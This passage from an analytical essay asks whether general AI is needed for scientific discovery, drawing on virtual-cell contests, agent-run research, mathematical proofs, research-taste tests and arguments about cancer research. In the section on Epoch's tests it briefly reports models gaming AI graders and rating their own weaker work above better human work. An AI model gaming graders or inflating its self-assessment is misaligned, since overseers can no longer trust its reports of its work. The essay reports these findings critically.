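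Model B does better on another reasonable metric, which is whether each prediction is closer to its own experiment than to the other one. Its prediction for gene X differs from the X measurements by a total of 6 and from the Y measurements by a total of 10, and its prediction for gene Y is also closer to the right experiment. Model A's predictions are equally far from both experiments.

Model B is the better choice for a biologist who wants to know which genes depend on X, because it gets the pattern exactly right and only the size wrong, while model A gives the average response every time. But model B would badly mislead someone who needs to know how strong an effect is. The metrics disagree because the two models are flawed in different ways. A perfect model would score best on both, which is one reason to expect arguments about metrics to fade if models improve.

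In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, launched the Virtual Cell Challenge, inspired by the protein structure contest CASP, according to the institute's *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative*. Teams had to predict how human embryonic stem cells respond when experimenters reduce the activity of particular genes. Arc gave them some examples from the same cells and kept the results for other genes secret. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions.

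Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes three metrics: the mean absolute error, a discrimination score like the second metric in the example, and a score for naming the genes whose activity changed significantly. Almost all the models did worse than a simple baseline on the mean absolute error. The rules didn't penalise doing worse than the baseline, so the leading teams gave up on that metric and worked on the other two. One team showed that the discrimination score tended to rise when a model made its predictions larger, much as model B did. That team scaled up its own predictions and came third.

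The winner of the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge, BioMap Research, combined a deep learning model with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. It reported that AI alone "did not consistently outperform statistical baselines" on two of the three metrics. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how a method first described in 1970 led the contest for a while before finishing 15th. The blogger pablormier, whose team had used a small model that trained in minutes, complained in *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge* that there were no robust metrics with a clear biological meaning.

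The critics of the metrics were partly right, since the scoring rewarded some behaviour that had little to do with biology. But the models didn't do well on a broader assessment either. Arc gave an extra prize for the best average rank on seven metrics, and still concluded that models were not consistently beating naive baselines across all of them. The episode fits the argument for generality quite well in one respect, because the objective turned out to be wrong and people had to notice this and change it, which they did within a year.

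### The 2026 challenge

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a harder task and a broader score. Teams had to predict the effects of turning down genes in cell lines they had never seen altered. They received measurements of the unaltered cells and a list of 300 genes, and could train on any other data. Three cell lines were for practice, and three more decided the result. The task is closer to what biologists need, because many important cells, such as rare cells or diseased tissue, are difficult to experiment on.

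The score was an average of six metrics. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* that Arc scaled each metric so that predicting the average response earned 0 and repeating the experiment on real cells earned 1. The median team on the practice leaderboard scored 0.071, so most teams now did better than predicting the average response, though not by much.

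Illumina, a company that makes gene-sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.4399. FlowState, a pair of independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and the drug company Xaira came third with 0.3263, according to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). The winning score is, very roughly, 44% of the way from the average response to a repeat of the experiment. This is real progress by specialised systems on a task they had failed at a year earlier, but it is still far from a virtual cell that could replace the experiment.

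The leading teams relied largely on earlier experiments. Biologists had already reduced the activity of nearly all of the 300 genes in other cell lines and published the results. The top five teams all started from measured responses like these and adjusted them to the new cells. Even Xaira, which had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, combined the model's output with results from earlier experiments and corrected it statistically.

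DeepTech also reports Arc's analysis of what went wrong. When experimenters turned down the same gene in different cell lines, the real responses had a similarity of 0.55. The ten best models on the practice lines predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. They had learned what cells have in common much better than how they differ. They also predicted too much change. A typical experiment significantly altered 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said at the award ceremony that the models didn't yet add much to a real measurement from another cell line.

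Of the final three lines, the one from a brain tumour responded most strongly. The median experiment changed 102 of its genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two. The models did markedly worse on this line. For now, predictions would be least reliable for researchers studying unusual tumours, who have the most to gain from a virtual cell.

### General-purpose models at work on the cell

All of this evidence is about systems built for one task. If those systems fall short in cell biology because they are too narrow, more general ones should help with the work left to people. No general AI exists to test, but language models are much more general than AlphaFold, and two projects have used them on cells in quite different ways.

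C2S-Scale, which Google and Yale University released in October 2025, turns cell data into text. It represents each cell as a "sentence" that lists its genes by name, from most to least active. A language model can then learn from cell data and written biology together, which is one way to combine different kinds of evidence. The largest version has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and is adapted from Gemma, Google's family of open language models.

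The researchers gave the model a difficult question about cancer. Some tumours escape the immune system because their cells display too few of the protein fragments that immune cells use to recognise them. Interferon, a natural signalling molecule, increases this display. The researchers wanted a drug that would strengthen the effect of a little interferon but do little without it. They used the model to simulate more than 4,000 drugs in both situations, and it picked out silmitasertib, which nobody had reported to have this effect. In laboratory tests on a type of human cell absent from the training data, the drug alone had no effect, but with a low dose of interferon it increased the display by roughly 50%.

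This was a useful prediction, and an average response would not have produced it, because the answer depended on the cell's surroundings. But it is a single success, so we don't know how many of the model's other suggestions would fail. As usual, people chose the problem, thought of comparing the two situations and decided what would count as a good result, while the model ranked the drugs.

Wang and colleagues went further by giving much of the research to AI agents, language models that can write and run programs. The team entered the 2026 challenge with little experience of modelling cells. Groups of agents proposed, built and tested methods, while another agent managed the search and talked to a human researcher. Over 34 days, the agents ran 4,550 experiments on a computer, at an estimated total cost of $7,703. The resulting model scored 0.2199 on the final cell lines, placing the team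 102nd of 807.

The part of the project most relevant to the argument from missing objectives is how the agents judged their own work. Arc allowed only two official results a day, so they needed a substitute score, which they calculated by predicting experiments whose results were already public. The first version correlated poorly with the official score, at 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. Later, the managing agent noticed that some changes improved the official score but lowered the substitute. It traced the problem to the stem cells in the substitute test, where biologists had counted about 54,000 RNA molecules per cell, compared with 20,000 in Arc's cells. The agent discarded counts at random until the totals per cell matched, and the correlation rose to 0.88.

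A system well short of general AI did part of a job that is supposed to need general intelligence, which is deciding what counts as a good answer. But Arc had already chosen the real objective, and the agent only had to find a good proxy for it. The largest single improvement began when the human researcher noticed that one of the six official metrics had been stuck at zero in every entry. That metric gave no credit for errors above a certain size, so the agents couldn't see whether a change had made those errors smaller or larger. After the researcher pointed this out, the managing agent added the raw error as a separate target, and the score soon rose from 0.134 to 0.179.

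Wang and colleagues classified all 302 messages that the researcher typed. Only 178 steered the work, and half of those had ten words or fewer. The agents reliably followed rules that the researcher could state exactly, such as never submitting an entry without permission, but they were worse at judgement. The researcher had to ask them 14 times to use idle processors, and about 13 times to keep exploring after a success. The agents didn't need less steering as the month went on.

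On this evidence, people still contribute something the agents lack, but only a little, and in this case it wasn't expertise in biology. This gives some support to the view that a more general system could take over the rest. It doesn't show that such a system would produce a much better model of a cell, because 101 teams finished ahead of the agents.

### Generality, measurement or an agreed objective?

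An agreed objective can't be all that is missing, because the entrants in 2026 all worked towards the same six metrics and the best team got less than halfway. Those metrics cover only the RNA in cells after an experimenter has turned down one gene, which is a small part of what a cell does. *VCBench* (2026), another benchmark, adds tests with chemicals and with cells from different donors, and a complete virtual cell would also need to model growth, shape and the movement of proteins correctly. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* recommends choosing metrics to fit the intended application. A cell model has many applications, so there may never be one objective for a whole cell, even if a very intelligent person or machine looks for it.

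There is more direct evidence for better measurement. In the comparison by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, data from other perturbation experiments improved predictions more clearly than any increase in the model's size or sophistication. Illumina (2026) credits its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of perturbation experiments that covers more than 200 cell lines, according to DeepTech. The contest wasn't a controlled experiment, and Illumina may also have used better statistical methods. But its lead over the second team was five times as large as the gap between second and seventh place.

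FlowState is the best counterexample. Its two members had no lab and no foundation model. They gathered 222 public datasets from 128 studies and worked hard to make them comparable, since the original labs had used different methods and even different gene names. Wang and colleagues also used public data, but only 13 datasets, and scored about a third lower. The difference in method may explain some of that gap. Still, it seems that existing data contain much more than most teams have extracted, and that patient, intelligent work can extract it. A general AI could do this work quickly, and today's agents already do part of it.

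There must be a limit to what an AI can learn from existing data. If two kinds of cell look alike before an experiment but respond differently to it, for reasons nobody has measured, no amount of intelligence will find the difference in that data. A general AI might work some of it out from chemistry, which is roughly the purpose of Hassabis's ladder. Otherwise it would need the experiment done, just as human researchers would. It might choose its experiments so well that it needed fewer of them, which would make the work much faster, though the results so far give no estimate of how much.

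The argument from missing objectives therefore seems too weak to show that modelling a whole cell needs general AI. The argument is right that no fixed objective covers the whole task, but people can divide the task into questions that do have objectives, and they can revise an objective when it fails, as Arc did. Many users will never need the whole problem solved. A drug company that wants to know whether a compound will poison liver cells can score a model on that question alone, and the model's errors about the rest of the cell won't matter much to the company.

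## Do general systems outdo specialised ones in science?

Today's general-purpose models may or may not count as general AI, but they now do enough scientific work to be compared with systems built for one task. Mathematics allows the fairest comparison because both kinds of system have attempted the same exam.

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school pupils six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems on them, AlphaGeometry 2 for the geometry and AlphaProof for the rest. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It had trained on millions of problems by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each proof that Lean accepted. The following year DeepMind used Gemini, its general-purpose model, in a mode called Deep Think that gives it longer to reason.

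| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Points | 28 of 42, one short of gold | 35 of 42, enough for gold |
| Form of the problems | Formal language, after people had translated them | Ordinary English |
| Time | 19 seconds for one problem, up to three days for others | Within the pupils' limit of 4.5 hours a day |

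OpenAI tried an experimental general-purpose model on the 2025 problems, and it also scored 35. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists these results among the year's main advances, but adds that leading systems still struggle with some apparently easier tasks, such as counting the objects in an image.

Gemini had an extra year of research behind it, and DeepMind had given it more training in mathematics, a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. Specialised systems had improved too, and Aristotle, a Lean-based prover from the company Harmonic, also solved five of the six problems in 2025. The general models had caught up with the specialists but not overtaken them. Their advantage was that they didn't need a person to translate the problems, which would matter a great deal on problems that nobody has prepared beforehand.

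### The Riemann hypothesis

Olympiad problems have known answers and resemble thousands of earlier ones. The Riemann hypothesis was much harder, and nobody knew whether it was true. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all these other points have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would mean that the count of prime numbers differs from its expected value about as little as possible. Computers had checked more than twelve trillion of the points without finding an exception, but checking individual points cannot prove the conjecture for all of them, because there are infinitely many.

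The newsletter Understanding AI reported that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's general-purpose model. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, ran his own checks and confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared later that month.

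A proof in Lean begins with an exact statement of the theorem, and every later step must follow by fixed rules. A small program then accepts or rejects the result. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, doubt that today's AI can do natural science on its own, but they exempt mathematics because a proof assistant either verifies a result or returns a detailed error within seconds.

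Mathematics has a very clear objective because a proof is either valid or not, whereas perturbation models can score well on one metric and badly on another. It also meets Hassabis's other two conditions. There are endless possible proofs to search through, and a computer can check each attempt with very little computation, so a prover can generate much of its own training data, while AlphaFold depended on biologists for its data.

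Mathematicians want more than validity, however. Lean accepts both the 17-million-line proof and the 76,000-line proof, though any person would rather read the shorter one. It also can't measure whether a theorem was worth proving. In this case, Riemann had posed the question 167 years earlier.

The result is strong evidence for premise 2, that general ability carries over to problems nobody trained the machine on. Anthropic couldn't have trained Claude on a proof that didn't exist, and it built the model for a very wide range of other work. But the ability didn't have to carry over very far, because developers can train a model on as many checkable mathematical problems as they like, and Alpöge steered the early part of the search. A model that goes beyond everything known in a subject where answers can be checked instantly could still get nowhere in one where checking takes months, or where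 scientists disagree about how to judge an answer.

It is weaker evidence for premise 4, that specialised systems would fail or lag. No specialised prover had settled the hypothesis, but nobody appears to have given one the same computing power and a mathematician like Alpöge to guide it.

### Weather, proteins and chemistry

Weather forecasting is a different kind of problem, and specialised systems are far better suited to it. GraphCast, which Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, uses 227 quantities, such as temperature and wind at various heights, at each of about a million grid points covering the globe, so a single snapshot contains about 236 million numbers. The network takes two snapshots six hours apart, predicts the next one, and repeats this until it reaches ten days ahead. It learned from 39 years of weather records and beat the leading European physics-based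 forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures.

A language model reads text a small piece at a time, which is a very poor way to take in 236 million numbers. Google therefore connected the two kinds of system. In late 2025 it began using WeatherNext 2, a later weather model, to supply the forecasts in Gemini.

King describes a more direct test of a similar arrangement in chemistry. ChemCrow, a 2024 system, gave GPT-4 access to 18 specialist chemical tools, and its designers compared its answers with those of GPT-4 alone. Chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers, particularly on harder tasks. When GPT-4 did the marking, it rated its unaided answers higher, although they were more often wrong, if fluent. GPT-4 is now very old, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current models, but the test shows why a specialist's judgement of an answer can be more reliable than a general model's.

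In 2026, general and specialised systems still mostly did different work. King writes that most scientific AI systems automate one task, and puts AlphaFold and weather models in a separate class from language models that can select tools and write code. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, agrees that specialised systems remain in wide use, but sees a broader move towards "more universal AI systems" in AlphaFold's history. AlphaFold 3 covers DNA, small molecules and ions as well as proteins, but it is still specialised, because it takes a list of molecules and returns their positions.

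Nobody appears to have published a comparison in 2026 between a general-purpose model and the best specialised systems for predicting weather or protein structures. There may be little reason to make one, since a well-designed general system would use the specialised system as a tool. This supports Hassabis's view that a general AI could rely on specialised tools. It also means much of a general system's value in these fields would come from deciding what to predict, which tool to trust and what to do with the result. Researchers have begun to test that kind of judgement, which they often call research taste.

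### Choosing between research proposals

AI safety research is a good subject for such a test because many of its questions have no answer that a computer can check. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences in which a researcher was strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

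They estimated that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Tossing a coin would give 50%, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points,

so even the best model was slightly less than two standard errors above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both at the frontier on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

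Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same prompt, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different prompts. If those pairs were among the 92, it agreed on only about four of the other 18. Developers could probably correct any such bias through training.

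The standard is also questionable, because nobody carried out the proposals to see whether the experts were right. The test measures only agreement with the experts, who agreed with one another just 53% of the time before their discussions. A model with better judgement than theirs would get a poor score, though the models that scored near chance are unlikely to have better judgement.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and measured the more than 90,000 proposals they wrote against the papers published in those areas in 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as human researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. A proposal can be good without matching published work, but in a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers, most of all on their chances of success. The ideas that no human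 paper shared were rated lowest, so the models were probably not finding opportunities that people had missed.

Other tests suggest that models are good at designing studies when given a question. *TasteVal* (2026) found that on fixed problems, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments better than the paper's baseline of human experts. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

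*IdeaTaste* seems to contradict this, because its models found promising directions and then failed on the details. The difference may be that the models in *TasteVal* started with a fixed problem, whereas those in *IdeaTaste* started with a whole field's literature and had to narrow it down themselves. If so, the hard part is getting from a broad subject to a specific question that is worth the effort and likely to work out. Scientists do this every time they start a project, and AlphaFold's designers did it when they decided to predict structures rather than the steps of folding.

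### Doing the work of a research organisation

Tests of whole jobs avoid some of these problems. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. They held the models to the same standard as people. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's marking scheme.

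A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. None met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings, and they rated their own work above human work that was better.

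The two leading models had similar benchmark scores but differed by 17 points on work that a computer can't easily mark. This matters for premise 1, the idea of one general ability. The results fit the impression of Mowshowitz (2026), who finds in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what a user wants, and is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's opinion of one model, but a system that has learned to get high ratings from a grader would be a poor choice for research in which the grader might be wrong.

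OpenAI has measured agents on its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. In a November sequel, *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated how often agents finished the tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for two lengths of task:

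| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves finished models to users. Whether a computer can check the objective doesn't explain this difference very well, because engineers can test whether serving software works and how fast it runs. A checkable objective seems to help AI systems a good deal, but it doesn't make every task easy.

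The figures, including those for how long a person would take, are OpenAI's own estimates. They also measure success at tasks somebody had already chosen. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development", even though the heaviest users among its researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. Most impressively, agents doubled their success rate on the shorter tasks in seven months and nearly tripled it on the longer ones.

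### The case that AI scientists are not built for discovery

In a paper that first appeared in May 2026, Bisht and colleagues argue that progress of this kind won't lead to autonomous discovery in the natural sciences unless developers change how they build the systems. They accept that AI is already useful as a "co-scientist", which does part of the work while people do the rest. An autonomous scientist would have to choose the problem, form and revise hypotheses, run the experiments and interpret the results.

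The running example is the search for a solid material to replace the liquid electrolyte that lithium ions travel through in a battery. A good material must conduct ions well, stay stable next to the electrodes and be possible to manufacture. No single number measures all of this. Calculating stability takes hours and gives only an approximate answer. Making the material can take months, and a disappointing measurement may be due to a flaw in the sample rather than in the idea. If a system is directed to maximise conductivity, a person has already decided that conductivity is the thing to improve.

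Bisht and colleagues think language models are badly prepared for such work because they learn from published papers, which leave out most failures and much of the practical knowledge of a laboratory. They cite a 2016 study in which Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make crystals. The model chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. They also cite a 2026 evaluation by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%.

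Their own experiment concerns variety. Developers usually train language models to give answers that human raters like, which may push the models towards consensus. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology, and had each model propose ten new hypotheses for each paper. They then measured how similar the hypotheses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. On the materials papers, two hypotheses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, and two from different companies' models had 0.64. To turn such similarities into an effective number of different ideas, they used the Vendi score:

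Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

- The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between the *n* hypotheses, divided by *n*. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how the table's contents spread out in different directions.
- Ten identical hypotheses score 1, and ten completely unrelated ones score 10.
- Two hypotheses with a similarity of 0.7 score about 1.5.

On the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9 different ideas, and ten from ten different models counted as only 3.6. A laboratory would therefore get little more variety from consulting ten AI systems than from consulting one system ten times. But this doesn't show that ten scientists would have done any better, because the comparison is only between models, and hypotheses that extend the same paper are bound to have a lot in common.

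Results since May support some parts of this case and count against others. The Riemann proof doesn't affect the case, because Bisht and colleagues had already exempted mathematics. *IdeaTaste* found that proposals from language models can cite the literature as diversely as a human research community does, which weakens their claim about variety. It also suggests that more variety alone wouldn't help much, because the most unusual proposals were the weakest.

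Bisht and colleagues' central claim is that larger models and better software around them won't be enough. This already looks doubtful for designing experiments on a fixed problem. Hall and Myers mention analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models can complete half of a set of tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, and that models are also getting better at work that is hard to score. It is much less clear that models have improved at choosing what to work on. The newer models in Wang's rerun of TASTE did no better than the older ones, as Bisht and colleagues would expect.

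Part of this difference may come from what developers choose to train. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, points out that "number-go-up" tasks, which have a score anyone can verify, are the easiest to hand over to AI, while people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. Developers have had good commercial reasons to concentrate on tasks with scores. They might make quick progress on judgement too if they collected enough examples of it, in which case the weakness would be real but temporary. Bisht and colleagues themselves suggest training on public reviews of research proposals.

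Jedlička is more optimistic about what AI can already do. He writes that a human scientist's role can shrink largely to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Bisht and colleagues would agree that people still define the objective, but they regard this as a large part of science, whereas Jedlička treats it as what remains after the machine has done most of the work. Both could be right about different fields, since defining the objective took very little effort for the Riemann hypothesis but may take most of a career for a new kind of battery.

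None of the new tests involved a laboratory, so they barely test the claims about practical knowledge and physical experiments. Specialised systems have trouble here too. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures by searching for ones that calculations showed to be stable. When DeepMind published them in 2023, other researchers had independently made 736 of them. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri later assessed the proposed materials and found that the great majority were not new, could not be made with current methods or had no obvious use. A more general system could help by choosing the few worth months of a chemist's time, but that requires choosing between research projects, and the models tested on TASTE were barely better than chance at such choices.

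## Is a shortage of intelligence what holds science back?

DeepMind's plan depends on premise 3, that a lack of intelligence holds up the great scientific problems. If scientists already have more good ideas than they can test, a machine that thinks of more is of little use to them. Emilia Javorsky (2026) denies the premise for cancer in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*. She is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. She also has a personal reason to examine the promise that AI will cure cancer, because her father had oesophageal cancer. About 20% of patients with the disease survived for five years at the time, and fourteen years later the figure was 21.9%.

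Javorsky is enthusiastic about AI for particular medical tasks, such as finding tumours on mammograms or predicting which compounds will be toxic. She objects to the promise that a superintelligence, which would far exceed people at almost everything, will cure cancer. In her summary of the essay, she writes that the great problems are "data-limited, regulation-limited, and incentive-limited". If she is right about superintelligence, her argument applies even more strongly to a general AI that only matches people.

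### What cancer research lacks

In the podcast interview *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (Center for Humane Technology, 2026), Javorsky says that an AI can reason from known rules in physics and mathematics, but that biology has no such first principles. A body obeys the laws of physics, but she estimates that simulating one person for a week from those laws would take the age of the universe, even if processors covered the Earth. She concludes that biological truth can only be measured, not computed.

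AlphaFold is a counterexample to that conclusion, since it computed structures that nobody had measured. But it learned from measured structures, which is why Javorsky calls it a data story as much as an AI story. The lack of first principles is therefore a serious obstacle mainly where data are also missing.

Cancer researchers lack much of the data they need. The United States has no national collection that links tumour genetics to scans and patient outcomes. Hospitals keep electronic records mainly for billing. Doctors seldom measure people closely until they fall ill, so researchers have little detailed data on healthy people. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* adds that measuring the contents of a cell kills it, so a biopsy shows a changing tumour at only one moment. Animal experiments are a poor substitute, because by Javorsky's figure 97% of cures in mice fail in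 people.

Better data are possible. Javorsky's favourite example is UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years with detailed scans and blood tests. Researchers have used ordinary machine learning on its records to predict Alzheimer's disease years before symptoms appear. In *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, Channing and Ghosh (2025) partly explain why such collections are rare. Universities give little credit for building datasets when they hire and promote people, although a good dataset can stay useful for decades and most models are soon out of date.

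Javorsky also says that there are already more scientists than laboratories can equip, so a data centre full of geniuses would simply join the queue. Others have noticed the same thing. *Systemic science flaw* quotes a 2014 paper in which the biologist Bruce Alberts and his colleagues said that successful biomedical researchers train far more scientists than they need to replace themselves. Scientific American reports that applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, rose by 12.9% in 2025 while the success rate fell by 29.6%. If the success rate is the share of applications that won a grant, the number of grants changed by a factor of

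1.129 × 0.704 ≈ 0.79,

which is a fall of about a fifth. This is good evidence that money is short. It is weaker evidence against premise 3, because a long queue of proposals doesn't mean that the funders pick the best ones, or that the best possible proposal is in the queue.

Javorsky's last group of obstacles concerns incentives and regulation. Doctors hold a new antibiotic in reserve to keep bacteria from becoming resistant to it, so it earns little. She blames economics for patients still not having access to halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI and validated in 2020. But the 2020 tests were on bacteria and mice, and her own figures for mice suggest that it might well have failed in people. A better example from her essay, which Marcus repeats in *F Cancer*, is tanespimycin, a cancer drug that was difficult to make and had little time left on its patent, so further investment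 was hard to justify whatever it could do for patients.

The rules that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to judge whether a drug works date from 1962. They suit testing one drug for one disease and averaging the result over all the patients. Javorsky points out that a drug that works remarkably well in 30% of patients may fail such a test.

### The cancer budget and the AI budget

In the essay's best-known comparison, Javorsky sets the budget of the National Cancer Institute, which funds most basic cancer research in the United States, against private spending on AI. The institute had $7.2 billion in 2025, and she says private markets will spend $540 billion on building superintelligence in 2026. The institute's budget is 1.3% of that sum, or about five days of the AI spending.

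The two sums aren't really alternatives, though, because a company that cancelled a data centre would be unlikely to give the money to the National Cancer Institute. One is a public research budget, which leaves out whatever drug companies spend on cancer. The other pays largely for data centres that are also used for chatbots, writing software and selling advertising, so not all of it is spending on superintelligence.

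Venture capital is a fairer test, because the same investors can choose between AI and biotechnology. Javorsky writes in her essay that biotechnology's share of funding is at a 20-year low, but says in the interview that its venture funding is at a 10-year low, which may be a different measure. Biotechnology's share can also fall when the amount it receives doesn't. If it receives $20 billion two years in a row while total funding rises from $100 billion to $200 billion, its share halves.

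She concludes in IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026) that people invest too much in computing and too little in tools for measuring biology and in large, high-quality datasets. She could be right, but the headline comparison is a poor argument for this conclusion. A better argument would show how much an extra billion dollars achieves in each use, and nobody seems to have calculated this.

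### More research, but how much more progress?

Javorsky's broadest evidence is that medical knowledge has grown rapidly without helping patients much. She writes that it was doubling every 50 years in the 1950s and, by some estimates, every 73 days by 2020, while cancer deaths and drug approvals stayed largely flat. The 73-day figure can't measure understanding, because five doublings a year would multiply it by 32 in one year and by about a thousand in two.

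The claim about deaths is doubtful too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says in *Machines of Loving Grace* that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for the last few decades. At that rate, they would fall by a third every 20 years. Total deaths can still stay high because the population has grown and aged. The FDA has also approved more new drugs a year since the mid-2010s than it did in the 2000s. Medicine has made progress, though too slowly for many patients, including Javorsky's father.

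The 2% figure is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecast. He expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into five to ten, and thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more. If the death rate fell by 2% a year, it would drop by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. A 95% cut would take nearly 150 years, so he must also expect better treatments than the present trend would bring.

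In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) make a more careful version of the argument about knowledge. They describe a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of scientific papers grows exponentially but progress doesn't keep up. AI could widen the gap by making papers easier to produce. They think science is better than a market at rewarding truth but worse at coping with a sudden change in technology, so they don't expect it to correct the problem quickly. AI may therefore benefit the individual scientists who use it and still slow science as a whole.

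Some evidence supports the worry. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes work by James Evans and his co-authors, who found that scientists using AI write many more papers, receive more citations and are promoted sooner, but that their research tends to concentrate on a smaller set of fashionable questions. These are correlations, and ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, expects AI to repeat the "productivity paradox", in which a new technology spreads long before it makes an economy more productive. If that comparison is right, AI will still benefit science, but later.

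Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is mostly about AI that helps people write papers under current incentives. It applies less directly to a general AI that could read the papers, find the mistakes and tell which results matter. A field with too many papers and too few people able to judge them is arguably short of intelligence.

Economists have found a similar pattern outside medicine. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb concluded that it takes more and more research to keep up the same rate of progress. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses their evidence in a model of how AI might affect research. In simplified form, it says:

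growth rate of Z = constant × Z^(φ − 1) × D

- Z is whatever the research improves, such as the number of transistors on a chip.
- D is the amount spent on research.
- φ (phi) describes how past progress affects further progress.

If φ is 1, the same spending keeps producing the same percentage growth. If φ is 0, each doubling of Z halves the growth from a given amount of spending, so spending has to double to keep growth steady. Evidence from Bloom and colleagues suggests that φ is below 1 both for the economy as a whole and for computer chips.

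A supporter of DeepMind's plan can take this as confirmation of the "ingenuity gap" and argue that problems get harder, countries can't keep doubling the number of scientists, and only machines could supply enough extra thinking. A critic can reply that the world has already added a huge number of scientists without speeding up progress, so adding artificial ones may not speed it up either. With φ at 0, ten times as much research would raise growth tenfold at first, but growth would return to its old rate once Z had risen tenfold, though most people would be very happy with that improvement.

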